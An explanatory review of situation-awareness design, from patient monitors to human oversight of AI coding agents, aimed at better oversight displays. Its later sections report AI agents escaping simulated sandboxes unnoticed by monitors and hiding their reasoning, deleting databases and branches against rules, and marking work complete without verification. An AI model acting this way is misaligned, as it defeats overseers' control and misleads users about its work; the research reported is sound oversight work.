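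Anesthesia staff typically look at a monitor for only one or two seconds at a time, so most of the studies measured how much people took in from a brief view. According to a brochure from Philips, which sells the display, 150 clinicians at two Swiss hospitals took part in the first study and learned to recognize all the visualizations from a six-minute video. The brochure also reports that people got more information from three seconds with the avatar than from ten seconds with a conventional monitor. MassDevice's *Philips launches Visual Patient Avatar monitoring solution* reports that the share of vital signs perceived in ten seconds rose by 57 percent and perceived workload fell by 12 percent.

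*The Mechanisms Responsible for Improved Information Transfer in Avatar-Based Patient Monitoring* used eye tracking and found that anesthesiologists looked at nine of the 11 vital signs more often with the avatar, which may explain why it improves information transfer. *Avatar-based patient monitoring improves information transfer, diagnostic confidence and reduces perceived workload*, a computer-based study of intensive care at several hospitals, found the three benefits in its title.

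These are mainly Level 1 gains, plus increased confidence. The avatar also sorts each reading into low, normal or high, so it has an advantage in tests that ask for those categories and a disadvantage in tests that ask for exact values. Slowly falling blood pressure looks normal until it crosses the limit, and the version in these studies showed no trends. Tscholl and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and recommend using the avatar alongside the numbers.

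Evidence about Level 2 comes from simulated emergencies with full teams. *Improving Visual-Patient-Avatar Design Prior to Its Clinical Release* reports that teams using the avatar recognized the cause of an emergency sooner. Recognizing the cause sooner matters more than noticing more vital signs, because treatment depends on the cause.

The display is now in use in operating rooms, but the first study of it in routine adult anesthesia collected the staff's opinions and did not measure their awareness or patients' health. Researchers in Zurich and New York have planned to compare monitoring records from before and after their hospitals introduced it, but had not begun the analysis when they submitted their plan. The comparison could show whether patients spend less time with dangerous readings, though other changes at the hospitals over the same period could also affect the result.

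### Better awareness without better performance

Military tests show why a team should measure both awareness and performance. Green and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Endsley in which an objective test of awareness showed that a new avionics system helped operators find enemy aircraft. Wattearachchi and colleagues describe a SAGAT study in which a new fighter improved pilots' awareness, but their mission performance remained disappointing. The pilots had not fully adapted their tactics to what they now knew, and the performance measures were poorly suited to combat.

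Both explanations are plausible, but a developer could use them to excuse almost any disappointing result. A test is more convincing if the developer states in advance which decision the new information should change. If a display shows enemy aircraft sooner, pilots should turn toward or away from them sooner, and the simulator can record when they do. A team can also train people in new tactics before the test, if the group with the old display gets as much training.

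The swarm study had the opposite problem, because performance changed but measured awareness did not. Participants did three five-minute tasks, each with a different pattern of hazards, and then repeated all three. Wattearachchi and colleagues measured performance as the distance between the target and the center of the group of working robots, so a smaller distance was better.

| Hazards | Median distance, first attempt | Median distance, second attempt | Change |
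|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 7.8 m | 2.5 m | Significantly better |
| Moving | 2.4 m | 9.5 m | Significantly worse |
| Spreading | 18.3 m | 11.9 m | Not significant |

Neither SAGAT nor SART scores changed significantly between attempts. The researchers concluded that people could learn to use the interface, but one improvement, one decline and one unclear result are weak support for that. They tested no other interface, so the study can't show whether the GDTA led to a better design than another approach would have.

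Their stronger finding is that, on the second attempt, people with higher SAGAT scores got the robots closer to the target (a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance). But they chose to analyze the second attempt partly because it had more significant correlations, a form of selection that Bakdash and colleagues criticize. The tasks were also too short for the usual SAGAT procedure, which requires a scenario longer than six minutes because the first freeze comes at three minutes and the second at least three minutes later.

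The study also found a correlation of −0.51 between SAGAT and SART, which means that people who knew more tended to rate their awareness lower. The researchers, however, describe this as agreement between objective and subjective awareness. If the sign is correct, a team relying on SART would have drawn the wrong conclusion about who understood the situation.

### How much of the method these studies test

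Many studies cite Endsley's definition or use some of the design principles, but few follow the whole process from analysis to test. The table compares four of the studies that come closest to doing so, including two that combined GDTA with another analysis.

| Interface | Finding the requirements | Designing the display | Testing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual Patient | No GDTA described | Endsley's principles, with ideas from NASA and Wittgenstein | Vital signs noticed, confidence, workload, simulated emergencies |
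| Tablet for a robot swarm | GDTA | Ten principles, mostly from research on robots | SAGAT, SART and performance |
| Humphrey's displays for emergency robots | Modified GDTA and cognitive work analysis | Two new ways of displaying information | Awareness, workload and performance |
| Program for the Rostock laboratory | GDTA and a model of the equipment | Tests laid out like recipes | Novices' performance |

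None of the four is a clean test of the whole method. The swarm study follows the full sequence most closely, but its designers replaced Endsley's principles with their own list. Humphrey's good results may be due to the other analysis or to the new way of displaying information. SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, lists a 2008 paper on applying SA-oriented design to the control of several unmanned vehicles, but that is the developer's own work.

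Developers also tested their own designs in the Zurich and swarm studies. This is normal for a new display and doesn't make the results wrong, but developers choose the scenarios, questions and comparison display, and can easily favor their own design without meaning to. A conventional monitor is a fair comparison for a hospital deciding whether to buy Visual Patient, but comparing the two is a weak test of Endsley's principles because almost any careful redesign might improve on a screen full of separate numbers.

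None of the four studies compares SA-oriented design with another design method. The reason is more likely to be expense than lack of interest, since Fang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Situation Awareness*, counted 2,860 empirical studies published between 1975 and 2024. If one team used GDTA and another used ecological interface design, the better display might come from the better team, so researchers would need several teams for each method. They would also need enough operators to test all the displays, and someone who had worked on none of the displays to write the queries.

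## Working out what a supervisor of AI agents needs to know

Researchers have begun adapting SA-oriented design to AI. An AI agent plans and carries out many steps, using tools, with limited human direction. Its supervisor has to follow the work, as a ship's pilot or an anesthesiologist does, and also follow the agent, which makes its own choices about how to do the work.

### Awareness of the task, the agent and the teamwork

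In *Supporting Human-AI Teams* (2023), Endsley says that people working with AI need situation awareness (SA) of the job itself (taskwork SA), the AI system (agent SA), and how the person and the system share the job (teamwork SA). As an example, Endsley applies SA-oriented design to automated driving in a Tesla.

Suppose a Tesla is steering itself toward roadworks. Taskwork SA includes knowing that the lane ends in 500 meters. Agent SA includes knowing that the car is becoming less able to detect the painted lines. Teamwork SA includes knowing that the driver has to change lanes. A driver who sees the roadworks may still crash if they expect the car to change lanes itself.

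In a 2018 talk, *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, Endsley listed questions that people should be able to answer before they trust automation. They include whether the system is working, whether its data are good, whether it is still inside its "programmed envelope", and whether what it does will serve the person's goals. The envelope is the set of conditions the designers planned for, which for a self-steering car might be divided highways in daylight. A coding agent has no such clear boundary, because it will attempt almost any request for software.

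The division of work between people and machines also changes more than it used to. Operators could learn fixed roles in training, but the National Academies point out that if roles shift during the job, people have to keep track of them as part of the situation. For example, a developer might let an agent fix small faults without asking but not let it touch the payment system. The developer then needs to see which rule applies to the change the agent is making now.

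### Transparency and explanation

Endsley distinguishes transparency, which supports awareness of the present and near future, from explanation, which mostly concerns the past and helps people build a better mental model. The National Academies add that explanations can also inform a decision directly if people have time to study them. A developer with an hour to review a change has that time, unlike a driver whose car is drifting toward a barrier.

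Longer explanations aren't necessarily better. MYCIN, an early medical expert system, explained its conclusions by tracing its chain of reasoning, and critics have compared such complete accounts to soliloquies. Explanations, even ones with no meaningful new information, can also make people rely too much on a system. A coding agent's fluent summary of its work carries the same risk.

A single confidence figure can be just as unhelpful. The National Academies describe a model by Endsley and Jones that separates uncertainty about the data, what the data mean, what will happen, and whether an action will work. If a coding agent reports 90 percent confidence in a repair, the developer can't tell whether the remaining doubt concerns a file the agent couldn't open or the repair itself.

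Researchers disagree about when people should get this information. Endsley argues that live displays matter more when an AI system learns, because people's mental models of the system go out of date. Others reply that people in demanding jobs have no attention to spare for evaluating AI as it works, so they have to get the information during planning or in a later review.

Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, sort information about an AI system into three levels that match Endsley's. Level 1 covers what the system did or is doing. Level 2 covers why it did so or is doing so, and what that means for its goals. Level 3 covers what it will do next, what it would do in a similar case, and what would have to change for a different outcome. They call all of this "explanation", so the term includes much of what Endsley calls "transparency".

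The framework starts from what a particular person needs to know, whereas Chen's transparency levels start from fixed attributes of the agent. Sanneman and Shah also stress that awareness of the AI is only part of situation awareness. For example, a display could describe a coding agent perfectly but omit the customer deadline that makes its slow progress a problem.

### How developers oversee coding agents

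Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at least weekly for their work. They found four forms of oversight:

- A priori control: setting limits before giving the agent a task, such as a list of things it must never delete.
- Co-planning: drafting a plan with the agent and dividing the work into small pieces.
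- Real-time monitoring: watching the agent work and stepping in when necessary.
- Post hoc review: checking and correcting the result.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the tasks were small enough to check afterwards. Some developers noticed trouble through indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Stepping in didn't always help. One developer couldn't get a misdirected agent back on track and had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

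The four forms are activities, so using them as the main goals of a GDTA would repeat the docking study's mistake of listing stages of the work. Developers co-plan and review with the same goal of getting software that does what they wanted.

### A worked branch for several coding agents

The following chart is an illustration for a developer supervising several agents. It draws on the published interviews, but no developer has reviewed it, so it is at the stage of a preliminary draft. The overall goal is to deliver software changes that work and do no harm. The main goals could be:

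- 1.0 Give agents work they can do well.
- 2.0 Ensure the change does what was intended.
- 3.0 Prevent damage to anything outside the change.
- 4.0 Keep the software understandable to the people responsible for it.

Goal 4.0 comes from a developer who reads and approves every line of code, because colleagues rely on that developer to know exactly how it works. The table expands goal 2.0.

| Subgoal and decision | Level 3, projection | Level 2, comprehension | Level 1, perception |
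|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 Make the intention clear. How might an agent misread this request? | Likely mistakes; work needed to correct them later | Ambiguities and unstated constraints; differences between the agent's plan and the intention | The request; the agent's plan; security and performance needs |
| 2.2 Direct attention where it matters most. Which agent's work needs attention first? | Each agent's next actions; harm if it continues; time until the harm is hard to undo | Departures from the plan; lack of progress; conflicts between agents' changes | Each agent's task, latest action and running time; questions waiting for an answer |
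| 2.3 Judge the result. How will the changed software behave in use? | Behavior in ordinary and unusual cases; effects on the rest of the system | Differences between intended and actual behavior; intended behavior that no test covers; changes unrelated to the request | Parts of the software that changed, in total and since the last review; test results; assumptions the agent made |

Subgoal 2.2 has the weakest support, because the developers did so little monitoring. The entry about changes since the last review has more support. Two developers said they had to review the code again each time an agent fixed something, and agents sometimes made unnecessary changes elsewhere. A list of changes like the one in CHEX could shorten those reviews.

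One developer's example shows why subgoal 2.3 needs more than test results. Someone asks for software that plans a trip from X to Y with a break at T. The software should also prompt the user for the length of the break, but the agent only adds T to the route. If a three-hour drive starts at 9:00 and the break lasts half an hour, the software predicts arrival at 12:00 instead of 12:30. A test that only checks whether T is on the route would still pass.

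The developer who sees "All tests passed" has accurate Level 1 information but doesn't know that no test covers the length of the break. A better display would list each intended behavior beside the test that checks it, so that "Arrival time includes the break: no test" stands out. That line would appear only if somebody had thought of the arrival time, which is why subgoal 2.1 includes the question of how an agent might misread the request.

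An analyst has to be careful not to confuse what developers say they look at with what they need to know. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of its work and passing tests as proof that the code was correct. The developers also skimmed summaries for problems and tended to trust the agent when they didn't know the subject. The researchers see these habits as necessary adaptations to having too much to check. The plan is a source of information, like the officer at the bow in the docking study. Asked why they read it, a developer might say they want to know what the agent did. The requirement is therefore "departures from the plan", which the plan alone can't show.

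### Other overseers have other goals

A chart for developers won't suit everyone who oversees AI. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which people with backgrounds in psychology or computer science checked an AI system's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every test, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use what they knew of the system's weaknesses to look for undeserved points, or to make sure borderline cases were graded fairly.

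To judge fairness, an overseer needs to know whether similar answers received similar points, a requirement that isn't in the coding chart. The overseer can't learn this by reviewing one test at a time, however clearly the screen explains each grade.

The participants wanted to understand their responsibilities and the system's decisions, to contribute something meaningful, and to exchange views with colleagues. A GDTA would probably miss the last two needs because they aren't information needed to make a decision. They still affect awareness, since a bored overseer is likely to stop monitoring the system.

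*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates oversight into real-time, systemic and compliance layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one AI-generated report, a system designer might watch for declining accuracy across thousands, and a compliance officer might order retraining after reports from patients. Each role needs a separate GDTA. If an agent makes the same mistake in 4 of 200 software changes, the four developers affected may each see an isolated error, while someone who sees all 200 changes can recognize a pattern.

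The law mostly describes what overseers must be able to do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and, as Dhanorkar and colleagues note, calls for overseers to understand a system's limitations and detect anomalies. A designer can use GDTA to work out what information overseers need to do this. For the grading system, detecting anomalies could involve deciding which kinds of answers the system is grading badly, which would require information such as its error rate for each kind. Gaube and colleagues add that overseers need enough control to act on what they notice, so the analyst should check that the overseer has the power to act on each decision.

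### Experts in a job that keeps changing

The pilots in the docking study had many years' experience, but nobody has supervised modern coding agents for that long. Dhanorkar and colleagues considered the technology so new that they didn't ask participants how long they had used it. Twelve of the 17 participants also worked at Microsoft, so they may share habits that developers elsewhere don't have.

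The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and agents have since become much more capable. Developers who give agents longer tasks may need to monitor them more, or may have found other ways to check their work. An analyst therefore needs to record the date of each requirement and repeat some interviews when the agents change substantially.

The goals should last longer than the requirements. People who managed human programmers decades ago also had to ensure that a change did what was intended. Experienced code reviewers and project managers can therefore help identify the goals and decisions even if they have never used an agent, though they would be less help with how agents fail.

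New experts may also not know which of their shortcuts are safe. A pilot who misjudges a turn finds out within minutes, but a developer who approves faulty code may not find out for months, if ever. An analyst who copies the developers' habits into the chart could turn an untested shortcut into a design requirement. Reviewing the chart with more developers might not expose the mistake, because they may take the same shortcut.

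Incidents provide a better check on the chart. Dhanorkar and colleagues mention an agent from the company Replit that erased databases. An analyst can ask what information would have let a supervisor prevent the erasure, and whether the chart contains it. The branch for goal 2.0 includes the time until harm is hard to undo, but not whether a backup exists, which belongs under goal 3.0.

### Tasks that nobody can list in advance

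A ship's pilot docks many different ships, but wind, current and speed matter every time. A coding agent's tasks vary more. It might change a font in the morning and move a million customer records in the afternoon, so no list can cover all the information that could matter to its supervisor.

The analyst can instead limit the permanent chart to requirements that apply to any task, such as the intended result, departures from the plan and actions that are hard to undo. The developer would add the rest during co-planning, in effect doing a very small GDTA for each assignment. For the customer records, the additions might be the number of records before and after the move, and how many failed to copy.

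If the agent writes those additions and has misunderstood the task, it may leave out the item that would reveal the misunderstanding. In the trip example, it would probably suggest checking the route but not the arrival time. The developer should write down at least one sign of failure before seeing the agent's list.

### Predicting what an agent will do

A ship's pilot can predict how the ship will turn because it obeys physical laws and the pilot has watched many other ships turn. Coding agents are less predictable. One developer said that an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off "on a tangent". A supervisor's mental model of an agent can also suddenly become outdated if the supplier updates the agent.

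Like users, developers lack a good model. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that developers can't yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. A GDTA can still list "each agent's next actions" as a requirement, but a display can usually show only the agent's plan, which the agent may not follow.

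A designer can partly replace this prediction with a limit, like the growing circle around a ship's last known position. The agent's permissions determine what it should be able to affect. An agent that can only read a database should be unable to erase it, whatever its plan is. If the agent can write to three databases, the display should show all three as exposed, even when the plan mentions only one. A limit is less informative than a good prediction, and it fails if the agent gets around its permissions, but the supervisor can use it without understanding how the agent makes decisions.

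Past results can also help. If 6 of an agent's last 50 changes of a certain kind needed major corrections, the developer has reason to expect that about 12 percent of similar changes will too. That record may no longer apply after a model update, so the display should show when the count predates one.

### Information that may not exist in a usable form

When a GDTA for a power plant lists something that no equipment provides, somebody usually has to install a sensor. With an AI agent, there may be no known way to measure the item reliably. The clearest example is why the agent chose a particular action.

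Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, but displaying it could mislead a supervisor. One developer estimated that agents were wrong about their own reasons roughly 10 percent of the time, while sounding very confident. AISI studies the broader problem of monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) describes as how well people can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

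AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for previously tested models was problems of about 6 minutes. A panel showing the model's reasoning would have been blank. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

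A record of actions doesn't fully replace the missing reasons. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what an agent can reach, while a monitoring program checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

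These tests involved explicit instructions and automated monitors, so they don't show how often agents conceal anything in ordinary use or how much a human supervisor would miss. But they give designers good reason not to count written reasoning as meeting the requirement. In an audit, designers should mark "reason for the action" as missing and label the text something like "agent's stated reason". They can then look for evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account, such as tests the agent didn't write.

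### Which steps carry over

The table gives a verdict on each step of the analysis for AI agents.

| Step | Verdict | What to do differently |
|---|---|---|
| Identify goals and decisions | Transfers unchanged | Nothing, but analyze each oversight role separately |
| Separate requirements from their sources | Transfers unchanged | Nothing; treat plans, summaries and test results as sources |
| Interview experts | Needs altering | Include people who manage human work; date the answers and repeat the interviews |
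| List Level 1 and Level 2 requirements | Needs altering | Keep a permanent list and add to it for each assignment |
| Validate the chart | Needs altering | Check it against incidents as well as expert opinion |
| List Level 3 requirements about the agent | Fails where nobody can predict the agent | Show what the agent is able to affect, and its record on similar work |
| Hand every requirement to the display designer | Fails for the agent's reasons | Mark them as unavailable and look for independent evidence |

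## How well the design principles hold up in AI supervision

A display based on a list of what supervisors need to know won't necessarily help them. Several experiments from 2026 provide some evidence, because researchers varied what people could see while overseeing AI agents. None was designed to test Endsley's principles, but most of the displays follow one or two of them.

### An overview of several agents

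Endsley's advice to keep all of a person's goals in view suits developers who run several coding agents at once. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 such developers in *ParallelPilot*, who typically ran three agents at a time. The developers forgot what they had told each agent and overlooked agents that had stopped to ask a question.

The team then built a dashboard for developers to use alongside their usual tools. A planning page shows which tasks depend on each other or change the same file. On a status board, each task has a card that blinks yellow when the agent needs an answer and turns green when the agent reports that it has finished. Software also summarizes each agent's work at several levels of detail.

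Sixteen developers worked on two small apps for 20 minutes each, one with the dashboard and one without. Each app came with six tickets (written requests for changes). The last four rows are participants' own ratings from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Usual tools | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
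| Noticing when an agent had finished or needed help | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Feeling in control | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Throughput rose by 63 percent, but the differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. With only 16 people, the study could have missed a modest improvement in control. Still, the pattern makes sense, because the board mainly helps with Level 1 information, such as the fact that an agent has stopped. A one-line summary seldom gives enough detail to judge whether a busy agent has chosen a sensible approach, which is a Level 2 question.

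The dashboard may have weakened some developers' understanding. Two said that switching between agents' windows had forced them to work out what each agent was doing, which refreshed their memory. Another described relying on the dashboard as "giving up my internal representation."

Nobody had to review the code, so the extra tickets may include changes that a careful developer would have rejected. A language model also helped divide up the work, and the experiment can't separate its contribution from that of the display. Long and colleagues recommend making it quick to get from each status to the code and decisions behind it. They also suggest adjusting the level of detail to the task, since a change to a database's structure deserves more attention than a corrected typo.

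### Returning to an agent's work

Twenty minutes is too short to test how well people recover context. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) analyzed records of 45 real coding-agent sessions and found that 42 percent lasted more than 24 hours. When one session reused files from another, the median gap between them was 8.8 days. A developer returning after a week needs something like CHEX's table of changes.

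In *Sidekick*, Chang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a different aid with 30 people, who solved arithmetic problems while an agent copied test scores into a spreadsheet. The researchers had the agent make two mistakes in each column. Participants could follow its work through an ordinary chat, a chat plus a small window of text summaries, or Sidekick. Sidekick's window also showed a picture of the agent's screen and changed color when the agent ran into trouble. When participants returned to the agent, Sidekick replayed the agent's actions with spoken commentary.

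The final spreadsheets averaged 2.51 errors with the chat, 2.32 with the text window and 1.31 with Sidekick. Participants did not spend significantly more time monitoring the agent with Sidekick, and they did no worse at arithmetic.

The success of Sidekick's replay is surprising, because the high-speed replay that St. John and Smallman describe was worse than no tool. Unlike that tool, Sidekick highlights the changes and pauses the agent until the replay ends. An air defense operator can't pause the aircraft, so supervising an agent can be easier in this respect.

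Most participants said the colors helped them step in on time. But the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row, so an isolated wrong score might not have changed its color. The replays and pictures may have helped more than the colors did. The text window's color never changed, which one participant said "made it seem everything was fine," so a status color that doesn't respond to errors can be worse than no color.

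### What a passing check does to attention

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied a similar kind of false reassurance. Thirty-six people who knew some Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in two others, and had a silent defect that the checks missed in the remaining two. The instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

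Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. In 34 of the other 43 (79 percent), they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far participants got.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different problem | 5 |
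| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the software had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a $20 charge followed by a $20 refund would reveal the error, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. Most participants who missed a defect had checked something, but hadn't considered what could be wrong with the particular program they were checking.

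A passing check affects both kinds of attention. Someone whose goal is to hand over finished code takes the pass as a sign that they have reached it and stops looking for more information. One participant said, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct." The silent defect triggers no alert, so nothing draws their attention back. The pass is an example of misplaced salience, because it is more prominent than the requirements it leaves untested.

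Trusting a solution that passes its checks is usually more reasonable than it was in this experiment. Four of the agent's six solutions were defective and the checks caught two, so half of the solutions that passed still had a defect. If 10 percent of changes were defective and tests caught 80 percent of those, only about 2 percent of the changes that passed would be defective. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people miss silent defects than of how often they will miss them at work.

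A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and some defects were much harder to find than others. Overall, participants fixed about 40 percent of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a failure. If the effect fades this quickly, a warning should appear beside the change it concerns, because a general reminder to be careful would soon wear off.

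Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces show what a passing test establishes and which requirements remain untested, though they haven't tried this. Displays should also show whether an agent's report of success has been checked. In the sessions that Khan and Kumar K S analyzed, agents marked 322 to-do items complete after editing code. For 186 of these, or 58 percent, there was no test or other verification between the edit and the mark. Labeling those items "Reported complete, not tested" would be more accurate than giving them a green tick.

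### More output than anyone can read

No layout can enable a supervisor to read everything that coding agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements showing that these agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens a second, where a token is about three-quarters of an English word. An average adult reads roughly 5.3 tokens a second. One agent therefore writes six to nine times as fast as its supervisor can read, and three agents write 19 to 26 times as fast.

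People skim the work of AI agents. Long and colleagues describe a study of more than 100 developers in which 94 percent missed sabotage that an agent had inserted into their work. Even when a monitoring program warned them explicitly, 56 percent accepted the malicious code.

Organizing an agent's output can help people supervise it. Pu, Cai and colleagues studied waits of a minute or so while an agent works in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026). The agent users they interviewed found the agent's written reasoning hard to follow, but lost concentration when they switched to something else. They built Sidecar, a panel beside the agent's chat that lists decisions the agent has made without instructions and ideas the user might explore. Each decision links to the evidence for it.

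Sixteen people made either web apps or videos, using the panel for one task and working without it on another. With the panel, they spent 13 percent of their waiting time in other browser tabs, compared with 35 percent without it. They felt more involved, and six noticed unwanted decisions while the agent was still working. But their median rating of mental demand rose from 2.5 to 5 out of 7. Some of the demand came from useful thinking about the task, and some came from relating the panel to the agent's work.

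The best content also depended on the person. A designer without a coding background saw notes about an algorithm but wanted to know where the agent had got its spacing and fonts. A separate GDTA for designers might have identified this need.

Software that picks out decisions will also miss some. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models records of real coding sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The models had to find the decision that led to the objection and the evidence for it. None scored above 0.61 out of 1 on any of three measures, even when the researchers organized the records to make the task easier. Newer models may do better, but users still need a way to reach what the software leaves out.

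### Approval prompts as alarms

Many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. If nearly all the requests are harmless, people learn to approve them without checking them, a form of alert fatigue called approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. Some users accept this risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. If checking a request properly takes 30 seconds, 200 requests take 100 minutes.

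The prompts are often uninformative too, which contributed to 31 incidents. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Endsley and Jones's principle that people need a way to confirm an alarm suggests that the prompt should show what the command would change. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that such previews mostly accompany file edits, while the typical prompt for a command is a single line of code.

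Asking the user to approve a whole plan means fewer prompts, but the agent may depart from the plan. Software can also screen the requests and pass only the risky ones to the user. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a test in which automated screening missed some actions the user had not authorized. It also cites Michael and Roesner's review of permission systems, which found that users often have to choose between repeated approvals and automated decisions they can't inspect.

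Users who turn off approval prompts may still oversee the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve actions automatically more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They may be reserving their attention for signs of trouble, although the data don't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

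### Controls that cover less than people think

Endsley and Jones advise designers to make an automated system's current mode obvious. With agents, people also need to know what each control covers. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 incidents from public reports about three coding agents. In 17 of them, a control existed but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. For example, one person stored safety rules in a project folder. The agent loaded them only when it opened files with a particular tool, so the rules had no effect when it edited files another way.

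In three incidents, a control failed even though the user understood it correctly. One developer wrote rules against deleting branches, which are separate lines of work on the same software. The agent's settings listed 14 rules as active, but the agent twice deleted a branch. The list showed that the software had loaded the rules but not whether it enforced them. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same flaw. A display of what an agent is allowed to do should therefore be based on tests of whether the limits hold, not just on the settings.

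None of the reports describes someone noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 the user noticed only after damage had occurred. People may catch such problems early but have little reason to report them. Yan chose detailed reports and did all the coding alone, so the counts don't measure how common each problem is beyond these incidents.

Stopping an agent could also leave its user unsure what had happened. One user typed "STOP" when an agent began making unwanted edits. The agent stopped editing, but then reversed its changes with a command that can destroy unsaved work. Yan recommends that interfaces show where each permission applies, what a stopped agent has left behind, and which version of the work a recovery would restore. These recommendations amount to Level 2 and Level 3 requirements for anyone who might have to intervene.

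### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Better displays may not be enough if the work itself wears people down. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the design of current agents has this effect. Overseers need attention, skepticism and knowledge of the work, but they practice all three less when an agent does the work and they approve it. Tired or inexpert overseers then approve more readily. If developers treat those approvals as evidence of success and train new agents on them, the agents may learn to produce confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

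Their remedies are partly for the companies that build agents and partly for the organizations that use them.

| Kind of remedy | Example |
|---|---|
| Friction at important moments | Reviewers record their own judgment before seeing the agent's recommendation |
| Fewer, better decisions | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all the changes together |
| Checks on the quality of oversight | Planted errors show whether reviewers are still paying attention |
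| Training | People regularly do the work without AI |
| Workload | Reviewers take breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Roles | Nobody approves work that they benefit from approving |

The evidence for short-term inattention is fairly strong. The evidence that people lose skills over time comes largely from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and from self-reports. Nobody seems to have followed overseers of AI agents for months and tested their ability to find errors.

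Dissanayake and colleagues found that advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of silent defects and beginners 17 percent, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. That is a reason to maintain people's programming skills rather than assume that practice with agents will make them better overseers, although the study included only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Participants also fixed 28 percent of silent defects in the first half of the experiment and 51 percent in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Some of that improvement may have come from practice, but planted errors might have a similar effect if reviewers learn which ones they missed.

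Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers' performance is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. Friction at every step would also bring back approval fatigue, so designers would have to reserve it for decisions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### The case for relying less on human monitoring

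The same evidence could support the opposite conclusion, that designers should stop relying on people to stay aware of what agents are doing. Agents are becoming more capable and may need fewer corrections. Automated checks can examine every change, whereas human reviewers get tired. People could then review a sample of the work thoroughly instead of skimming all of it. This would also avoid Endsley's automation conundrum, since nobody would have to stay alert while a reliable system ran.

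Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown that agents can do without oversight, and that regulations currently require it. They also argue that better tools can't prevent fatigue or give reviewers expertise they lack. These replies make a convincing case against abandoning oversight, but a weaker one against making it less dependent on continuous attention.

The value of sampling depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose an agent makes 200 changes, 4 of them faulty, and a developer reviews 20 at random. There is about a 35 percent chance that the sample includes at least one faulty change. Over thousands of changes, sampling gives a good estimate of how often the agent fails, but it lets most faulty changes through. This may be acceptable when someone can correct them later, but sampling does not protect against an agent that deletes the only copy of a database.

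A sensible approach is to apply enforced limits and automated checks to everything, review a sample of the work that is easy to reverse, and require human approval for the few actions that are hard to reverse. The person approving an action wouldn't need to have watched the agent all day, but would have to understand the situation quickly. Displays that help people catch up would therefore become more useful, and displays that support constant monitoring less so. Designers could test a display by showing reviewers an unfamiliar request and timing how long they take to say what it would change and whether a backup exists.

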